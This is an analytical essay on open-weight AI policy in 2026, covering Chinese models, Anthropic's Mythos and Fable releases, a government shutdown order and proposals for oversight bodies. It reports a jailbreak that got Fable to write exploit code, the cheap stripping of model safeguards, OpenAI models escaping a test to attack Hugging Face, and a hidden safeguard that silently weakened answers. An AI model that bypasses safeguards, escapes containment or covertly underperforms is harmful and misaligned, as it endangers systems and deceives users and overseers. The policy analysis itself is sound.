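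Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two bills that had not become law by mid-October. One would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or any software built on them. The other, part of the Senate's annual defence bill, would bar the Defense Department from using models by at least ten Chinese companies, along with models that others derive from them. A software company that wanted government customers would then have to avoid using Kimi for them, and might find it simpler to avoid it for all its customers.

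No Chinese laboratory had been added to the Entity List by then either. Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun to defend itself by banning tens of thousands of accounts and, it said, cutting by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. If these measures work, the leading closed developers may be able to make open models lag further behind without any new law.

### Access, competition and customer control

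The signatories argue that access to published models lets start-ups, hospitals and universities build on them without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. According to Mozilla, the best open model on 1 September scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

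These are good reasons to want small open models. But a rule against publishing the most dangerous systems would still allow a model that fits on a phone, so the example of the cassava farmers doesn't help much with the harder question of whether to publish a model as capable as Kimi K3.

The signatories argue that open weights create competition among cloud services, chips and applications as well as among developers. Any company with enough servers can host a published model, so hosts have to undercut one another, and closed developers have to charge less or offer something better.

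Customer control is perhaps the strongest part of their case. A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data private, and no provider can change the model or switch it off. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, which published *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), uses closed models for general analysis and drafting, and open ones for privileged material that must not leave its systems. Customers of closed models have less protection. In June 2026, an export order forced Anthropic's two most capable models offline for nearly three weeks.

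Political activists may need this independence more than companies do. A dissident, for example, has reason to prefer a model that keeps no records on a company's servers. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerates, however, when it calls open models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism.

However, owning a copy of a model doesn't entitle anyone to the next version. Sharma compares China's strategy with the way Huawei sold telecoms equipment, saying that a company gives the weights away, sells the services around them and ends up with customers who depend on it. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing did so, a business that had built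 on Kimi could keep running its existing copy, unlike the customer of a closed service that shut down. But it would fall behind its competitors unless someone else published a model as good as the restricted ones.

### Safety through inspection

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once they are public, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that secrecy is also dangerous, because a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and if most of society relies on a few such models, each is a single point of failure. They add that many people can examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards.

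Researchers who have a model's weights can learn things that customers can't. They can record what happens inside the model while it answers, retrain it to find out which abilities its refusals conceal, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. If a closed developer replaces its model, outside researchers can no longer check results from the old one.

The signatories also rely heavily on a comparison with open-source software, which is less convincing. Programmers can read source code to see what it will do, but nobody can do that with trillions of weights. The House committees found that Chinese models can behave in ways ordinary tests may not detect, and publishing the weights doesn't solve that problem. Developers of open models usually keep their training data secret, so inspectors can't search it for the cause of a fault.

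Fixing an open model also does less to stop attackers than fixing open-source software. When a programmer fixes a security hole, installing the new version protects users from attackers. But someone who wants a model's help with an attack will keep using the version without a researcher's added safeguard. Inspection therefore protects people from hidden faults in the models they use, but not from other people's misuse of those models.

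### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July. He denied that his company had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses.

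Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. Open weights are irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret for the army. He also worries about misuse, where he thinks open weights can be riskier than closed ones because a developer can hardly monitor them or enforce limits on their use, and can't withdraw them after a mistake. He agrees with the signatories about access, customer control and, for at least some uses, competition. But he does not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

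He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production.

A simple calculation shows why the answer may differ between fields. Suppose that closed models gain a dangerous ability first, that defenders start preparing at once, and that an open model with the same ability appears some months later. The time during which people are exposed is then

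exposure = time needed for defence − head start

or zero if the head start is longer. If repairing a kind of software flaw takes two months and open models are four months behind, defenders finish in time. If developing and distributing a vaccine takes 24 months, the same head start leaves 20 months of exposure, and a head start of seven months still leaves 17. A short delay in publishing could make a great difference to computer security and very little to a pandemic.

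These numbers are invented, and Amodei offered no measurements. An attacker would also need laboratory skills that a chatbot might not be able to provide. He treated the biological danger as a concern that tests should settle, and asked for mandatory testing of every model, open or closed, above a certain level of capability. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes much the same proposal, under which a model could enter the American market only after passing.

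The tests would have to be stricter for open models. If a closed developer discovers a problem after release, it can add a filter or withdraw the model, but an open developer can't do either for copies people have already downloaded. Testers would also need to find out what the model could do after someone had removed its refusals. Mishcon de Reya thinks an exemption for smaller developers is the right structure, but warns that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. It also warns that laboratories should not set the threshold alone. The rules would have to apply in China too, and Amodei thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

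He also asked the government to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Both measures would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That is consistent with his denial, since restricting those rivals doesn't require banning open weights. His motives matter less than whether he is right about attackers, and there is now some evidence on that.

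### What open models can do for an attacker

The best evidence concerns hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. It found the model four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate for cyber tasks alone. Epoch AI's shorter average lag of four months is for general capability.

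SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals would have been a weak barrier anyway. According to the House committees, a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from the Zhipu model that was newest in September.

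Kimi K3 did less well than its reputation suggested. AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, gave it access to a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. According to TechInformed, it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had deliberately made the network vulnerable, so a real company with people watching would be harder to break into.

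Zhipu's newer model narrowed the gap. In September an American frontier developer reported that the model could build complete hacking tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees don't name the developer, and any frontier developer has an interest in alarming Congress about a cheap competitor. But a five-month lag is consistent with the government tests.

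Hackers also appear to have used an open model in a serious attack. In late September and early October, they broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committees cite public reports that the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The case doesn't show that they would have failed without AI or with a closed model.

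### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and users have nothing to unlock. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still 48 points above the previous model's 33%.

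This is unsurprising, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one. A developer that wants to sell a good programming assistant can't remove that skill. The developer deserves credit for releasing a model that is worse at hacking than it could have been, but the filtering did not make the model harmless.

Filtering may work better in biology, where an attacker needs specific facts about particular organisms. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of them from EleutherAI and AISI, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data that excluded documents about topics that could help someone make biological weapons. They then tried to teach the models this material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (small pieces of text) and did no worse on unrelated tasks.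 Safeguards added after training had failed much sooner.

A filtered model could still use the missing information if the researchers gave it that information, so an attacker might get around the filter by giving the model a search tool. The models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a much more capable one might infer some of the missing information. Even so, filtering is the most promising compromise so far between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Amodei also thinks that new training methods might make open weights safer.

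### Defenders who need models that don't refuse

The signatories' argument about defence is strongest where closed models refuse legitimate work. Companies pay security testers to attack their systems and find the holes before criminals do. Even when the testers have a contract and written permission, their prompts still ask the model to help break into a computer. Mishcon de Reya says commercial providers regularly refuse such requests, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

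Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure their hacking ability. Hugging Face had to defend itself with commercial models that still had the usual limits, so the attacker had better tools than the victim. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. No open model was involved in the attack, and keeping the weights secret didn't prevent it.

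Mishcon de Reya concludes from this that limiting what defenders can use adds almost no safety if the likely attacker is a state, an insider or a laboratory with its safeguards switched off. That is sensible for those attackers, but many criminals are less capable, and the firm accepts that keeping weights closed makes their work more expensive.

Closed developers could meet much of this need by giving verified defenders a version of their models that refuses less, and Mishcon de Reya would prefer some arrangement of this kind. Defenders would then depend on a company to decide who qualifies, and a hospital's only security officer might wait a long time for approval.

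It may be too late to choose whether to restrict AI that can hack. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a warning from the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that nobody can now limit powerful hacking AI to well-meaning users.

### The case for resilience

Even if dangerous models are already in circulation, society can make attacks less likely to succeed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI affects society.

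Narayanan and Kapoor had explained the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Stopping proliferation requires every capable developer to keep its models secret, so it fails if one model leaks or one developer publishes its model. Trying to stop proliferation also concentrates AI in a few companies, so a failure at any of them harms everyone who depends on it. Resilience means protecting the targets of attacks. Email services can block fraudulent messages no matter who wrote them, and a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether the hacker used an open model, a stolen one or none.

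*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, also recommends measuring marginal risk, which is the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. It found that most studies of misuse had not measured this. By that standard, the Korean bank attack is weaker evidence than it first appears, because nobody has shown what the AI added. AISI's results are stronger evidence because they compare open models directly with the closed ones available a few months earlier.

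Resilience is the only protection left against weights that are already public, so even people who oppose further releases should want more of it. It is harder to rely on for unpublished weights. A bank can install a software update in a day, but many institutions run old systems and won't replace them just because a new AI model has been released. Resilience against an engineered virus would mean watching for outbreaks, screening orders of synthetic DNA and making vaccines quickly. Countries should do all of this, but they would need these measures in place before a capable model appeared, and AISI's figures suggest that they may have only months. Until the measures are in place, publishing a model with strong biological abilities would be reckless, because anyone could use it and nobody could correct a mistake.

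### Who still owns the computers

Open weights might not change who has power over AI, even if they were perfectly safe. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2024) argue in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in the industry. They accept that openness lets outsiders examine, reuse and extend a model. But building AI also takes data, human labour, programming tools and enormous computing power, and a few companies supply most of these whether or not the weights are public.

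Free tools can strengthen the company that gives them away. Meta created PyTorch, a popular set of programming tools for AI, and Google created a rival, TensorFlow. Outsiders who build with a company's tools improve them without pay and produce work that fits easily into its products. They also learn the company's way of working, which makes them useful future employees.

Kimi K3 illustrates the problem with computing power. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so someone would need 35 of these chips just to hold the model, or 18 if each weight were stored in half a byte. A large company or a university can manage this, but most people will rent the model from a cloud provider. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all signed the letter, are four of the five companies that held 71% of the world's traceable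 AI computing power at the end of 2025. If open models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the money will still go to these four and to Nvidia.

Renting an open model is still better for the customer than renting a closed one. Someone who dislikes Microsoft's price can move the same model to a smaller provider and keep what they built on it, so the owner of the servers can't raise its price much or forbid a lawful use that its competitors allow. Widder, Whittaker and West are right that this barely changes ownership, but it reduces what an owner can demand.

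Open weights therefore let more people use AI models and, if they have some skill and money, build with them, but they give nobody a say in what the leading developers do next. Meta once published its best models and later moved away from doing so, and users of the old weights had no say in that decision. The signatories did ask the government to pay for shared data and to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, which would help with the problem Widder, Whittaker and West describe. But these requests take up one sentence of the letter, and most of the public argument was about the threat of a ban.

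### Two letters and a two-tier industry

On 28 July, the day after Amodei's reply, employees of the frontier developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the means to slow AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who told his OpenAI co-founders in 2016 that the organisation should become less open.

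Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the two letters are compatible, although one is for fewer restrictions and the other for more. Open weights would embed AI throughout the economy and public life, while rules on the most advanced systems would make the few companies that build them indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the limits. In the resulting two-tier industry, everyone could adapt older models, but those few companies would keep the newest ones to themselves and advise the government on how to regulate them.

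The August testing system gives Scott's criticism some support. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, according to Fortune (2026), and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, by a method that may be secret. Smaller and open-source laboratories avoided the burden of a review, but they fear losing customers to closed models that look "government-approved".

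It's less clear that *Pacing the Frontier* would entrench the leaders. If the leaders slowed down and open developers did not, the open developers' four-month lag would shrink and might disappear. To prevent this, an effective slowdown would have to apply to anyone who reached the frontier, including companies that publish their weights. That would limit open development, but it would limit the leaders first. Scott's criticism is most convincing about who writes the rules. The public was not consulted on either letter, and an international effort run mainly by experts from the leading developers would give most people no more say than they have now.

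Some people would use the law to end the division. In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked governments to require the same of every frontier company. In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) replied that Amodei should support a tougher rule, requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow the race, presumably because a company that had to give its model away would earn far less from building the next one.

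The rule would release every dangerous ability along with the useful ones, which is reason enough to reject it for the most capable systems. It could also concentrate power further, because Gold exempts models that a company uses only internally. A developer could obey the law by using its best model itself and never selling it.

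## Restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic built a model that it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public, so it picked about 50 organisations that could use it. In June it released a more restricted version to everyone, but three days later it switched that version off worldwide because of an order from the American government. Very few people took part in the decisions to limit access to the first model and to shut down the second.

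### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

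Anyone who knows of such a flaw can exploit it until the maker fixes it and customers install the fix. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, attackers and defenders would have started searching for flaws on the same day. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find as many as they can, write the fixes and get people to install them.

Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, could use it to search their own systems, and so could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of use. The programmer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

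The head start lasted about five months, until Zhipu's open-weight model reportedly caught up with Mythos Preview at building hacking tools. A software company can fix a flaw in that time, but a hospital with old systems may not have installed the fix.

The benefits were also uneven. A repair to a web browser protects everyone who installs it, including people without access to Mythos, but an organisation outside the programme couldn't use the model to search its own in-house software for flaws. All eleven named partners were headquartered in the United States.

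### Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its existing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and if it seems to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

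One safeguard would make Fable give weaker answers than it could have, without telling the user, when the system detected that someone was working on frontier AI development. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page technical document but left it out of the launch post, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

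Researchers objected within hours. A researcher whose experiment fails needs to know whether the idea was bad or the assistant's help had been limited. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, then at a think tank, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype meant to justify a monopoly.

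Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction, as AI Central's *Grounded* noted.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a government letter received on 12 June ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

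The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including one of Anthropic's smallest models and one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

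Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. But if it is right, the order took a product away from a very large number of customers without taking anything useful from attackers. The government still had some reason for caution. Before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress in a short test towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find one eventually.

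Anthropic has since proposed that developers score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would give officials a better basis for decisions than a single alarming demonstration.

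On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions.

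Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had pressed OpenAI too, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### One company and one official

The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, accepts that withholding Mythos in April may have been the responsible choice. She objects that a single private firm made the decision without public deliberation and without having to answer to anyone. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, who wants a publicly supported research commons, makes a similar argument about the hidden safeguard in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.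 He objects to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make, rather than to the decision itself.

Neither critic denies the dangers, which makes their argument harder to dismiss. But someone had to decide in April, and Anthropic had no public procedure to follow. It could have released the model, kept it to itself or chosen who should have it, and the last was probably the best option. The criticism is a stronger argument for creating a procedure before the next such model arrives than against the choice Anthropic made.

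The June order moved the decision to the government without making it more public. AI Central attributes the order to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order did not require a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from everyone else, so a letter from one department cut off all of Fable's users within hours. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

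Customers in other countries have a further reason to worry, because they cannot vote for the officials who made the decision. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that such orders will encourage countries to build their own frontier models or find a less restrictive supplier. That would spread AI development more widely, but out of distrust between governments rather than an agreement to share it.

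### How close this came to exclusive access

Mythos gave Anthropic and its partners a limited form of the exclusive access that Forethought warns about, since an advantage in hacking could help with a coup. But it was far less capable than the AI in Forethought's scenarios. The partners included Google and Microsoft, competitors of Anthropic that had the expertise to notice misuse of such a model and strong reasons to report it.

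Project Glasswing resembles one of Forethought's remedies, which is to give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems. The main difference is that Forethought would also give auditors and legislators from all the main parties access to the most capable models. Anthropic named ten companies and the Linux Foundation as partners.

The restriction on AI research is more worrying than the one on hacking, because a developer that keeps the best research assistant to itself could widen its lead. It matters even though it affects only 0.03% of traffic, because the few people who build frontier models are the ones who could catch up with Anthropic or check its work.

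The way the government restored access is also a bad precedent. For four days in June, federal agencies and companies with official approval could use Anthropic's best model while the general public had neither version. I've seen no sign that anyone abused this. The public could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models, so the government's advantage was modest. But a president who wanted to stay in power unlawfully would find it very useful to choose who kept the best AI during a crisis.

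### Proposals to bind the developers

Several proposals would leave frontier AI with a few developers but limit what they can do with it.

| Proposal | What a developer would do | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before other partners get it | Voluntary |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body, July | Submit each frontier model for testing up to 30 days before release | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the United States |
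| OpenAI's agreed limits, November | Show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit on capability | An agreement among developers |

The private testing system that officials showed to companies in August is based on the executive order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that an earlier version allowed 90 days for review. The White House postponed the signing in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and then cut the period to 30 days.

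Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones to review. Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get a model early, whereas Anthropic chose its partners alone in April. This would give the public no more say than before.

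The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Fable. American developers can therefore choose whether to have a model tested before release, but the government can force them to withdraw it afterwards, and the standard for doing so is unclear. A company might respond by doing whatever officials ask, including things the law doesn't require.

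Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that the government would oversee and industry would mostly fund. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would set the benchmarks that define a "frontier" model and test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. It would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The rules would cover only frontier models, including open-weight ones. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers if necessary.

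Dario Amodei of Anthropic would go further and create a federal agency with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios also reported that critics fear such rules will entrench the largest companies. Hassabis's exemption for smaller models would help start-ups only until they could compete with the leaders, which is when they would need protection most.

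OpenAI's leaders had already called for an international body that could slow frontier development, in a post covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only as safeguards improve. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

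Despite that weakness, limits on capability could cover a developer's best model even if the developer avoided a release test by keeping it for internal use. Anyone who fears a coup worries most about a model that only its maker can use. But someone outside the company would have to measure the model and be able to stop the work. Without such an inspector, an agreement among developers would depend on each of them reporting honestly when it was about to lose its lead.

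### Lessons from Facebook's Oversight Board

Stanger thinks Hassabis's plan is much better than the improvised interventions of 2026, but she doubts that an industry can create its own overseer. She cites the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 as a supreme court for decisions about what people could post. By Stanger's account, the board eventually received more than $200 million and was the most serious attempt at self-regulation by any platform. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the company's rules on speech without consulting or warning the board.

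She concludes that a company that creates its overseer also decides what the overseer may review and for how long. The board could judge every case it heard independently and still have no power over the most important decisions.

The best reply is that Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), not Facebook's board. FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's financial regulator, and the law requires most brokers to belong to it. A broker who dislikes a ruling can't rewrite the rules, as Zuckerberg did. A body that covers several rival companies is also harder for any one of them to control, and each has a reason to want the rules enforced against the others.

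FINRA's own record, however, shows that an overseer with full legal authority can still be too lenient with the companies that fund it. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites a former head of enforcement who said FINRA's fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". A consulting firm found at least 13 that deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none of them in the first year.

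The reply also works only if the government is involved. In July the administration was reportedly considering an AI body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned their own authority. If no public regulator backs the new authority, it will be much more like Facebook's board than FINRA, and Stanger's objection will apply almost in full.

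Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory and for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, which finds that self-regulation has a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The June shutdown supports his concern about giving the executive more power. But a legislature can protect a regulator from the president by fixing its leaders' terms, requiring it to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. Neither the June order nor the companies' planned authority offers the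 public all of these protections.

### Identity checks for dangerous abilities

Stanger would sort AI models' abilities by how dangerous they are. People would have to prove their identity and location to use the most dangerous ones, and anyone could use the rest without this check. She compares the check to a driver's licence, which proves identity without requiring the holder to swear allegiance to anyone. Users could also take their accumulated history to another provider. Civil society would govern the system instead of the developers, through institutions such as public libraries.

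Anthropic moved towards part of this on 6 October, when it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work. Letting people apply is fairer than making them wait for an invitation, and it lets the company give more help to those it has checked. But Anthropic still decides what counts as dangerous, who qualifies and when to change the rules.

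Identity checks could have prevented the worldwide shutdown in June by letting Anthropic cut off only foreign nationals. But the government might then have kept the order in place for longer, because it would have affected only foreigners.

The comparison with a driver's licence has limits too. A verified account would help the police trace an attacker, just as a licence helps them find a driver after a crash, but it would do less to stop someone who had stolen an identity or didn't care about being caught. Applicants for access to the most dangerous abilities would therefore need to show a legitimate purpose as well as their identity, and someone would have to judge that purpose.

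Under Stanger's plan, an operator would also have to prove which software it was running, but it would not be able to see users' activity. This is hard to combine with monitoring for misuse. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that are spread across many innocent-looking requests. Some loss of privacy is probably justified for the most dangerous abilities, but it would be much harder to justify for ordinary use, where a dissident or a patient may have good reason to stay anonymous.

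Under any system of tiers, whoever sets the tiers decides which scientists need permission to do their work. At its launch, Fable sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, and Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the company's restrictions would obstruct work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic planned to let a small number of biomedical researchers use Fable without the biology safeguards, but everyone else had to wait.

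## Building capable AI outside the large companies

When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its users could move to another model, but nearly all the good alternatives also came from companies. Several groups want to change that. Some want governments and charities to pay for AI as a public service, some want to give researchers a shared laboratory, and some want to train models over the internet on computers with many separate owners. Critics usually object that none of these groups could afford to build capable AI.

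### Mozilla's proposal and Current AI

Mozilla made the case for "public AI" in a 2024 report. Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* compares the idea to public broadcasting, which exists alongside commercial channels rather than replacing them. Mozilla asked legislators to fund open infrastructure and research, offer financial incentives for public AI, enforce competition law and protect the workers who help make AI.

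Ayah Bdeir, who used to run Mozilla's AI strategy, now heads Current AI, a non-profit trying to build such a public option. Current AI began at the French government's AI summit in early 2025 with €100 million from France. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce also contribute. According to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, the commitments now exceed $400 million, and Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Bdeir stresses that none of these funders expects a financial return.

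Current AI has spent little of its funding so far. Its first grants, totalling $3.2 million, went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The organisations are collecting data in more than 50 African languages, making offline tools that keep Indigenous people's data in their own territory, and developing ways to audit AI systems. Current AI also worked with the Indian government's language unit to develop Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection.

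Language is a sensible place to start because companies earn little from languages with few speakers. When a company does add one, it may train on whatever text exists. For some Indigenous languages, that text is Bible translations by missionaries, which companies have used without first getting the communities' consent. Current AI wants the communities to decide, though Bdeir admits that none of the grantees has fully worked out who should own the data.

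In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot. Ten organisations, including Mozilla, Hugging Face and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks from parts they already had. The chatbot shows users how much time and energy they have used, lists the tools it uses during a chat, and lets them delete all their data with one click. It doesn't present itself as a person or try to keep people talking.

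These are good design choices, and a company that earns more when people stay longer might not make all of them. But Alpha Chat is an experiment, and its launch coverage gave no benchmark scores or user numbers. It could be built in seven weeks because someone else had already done the expensive part, training the model. Current AI has since announced a second version in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*.

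### Apertus, a publicly owned model

That model is Apertus, from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL. Current AI chose it after an independent evaluation of open-weight models, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The evaluation covered where the training data came from, how open each model was, how its makers governed it and how many languages it handled.

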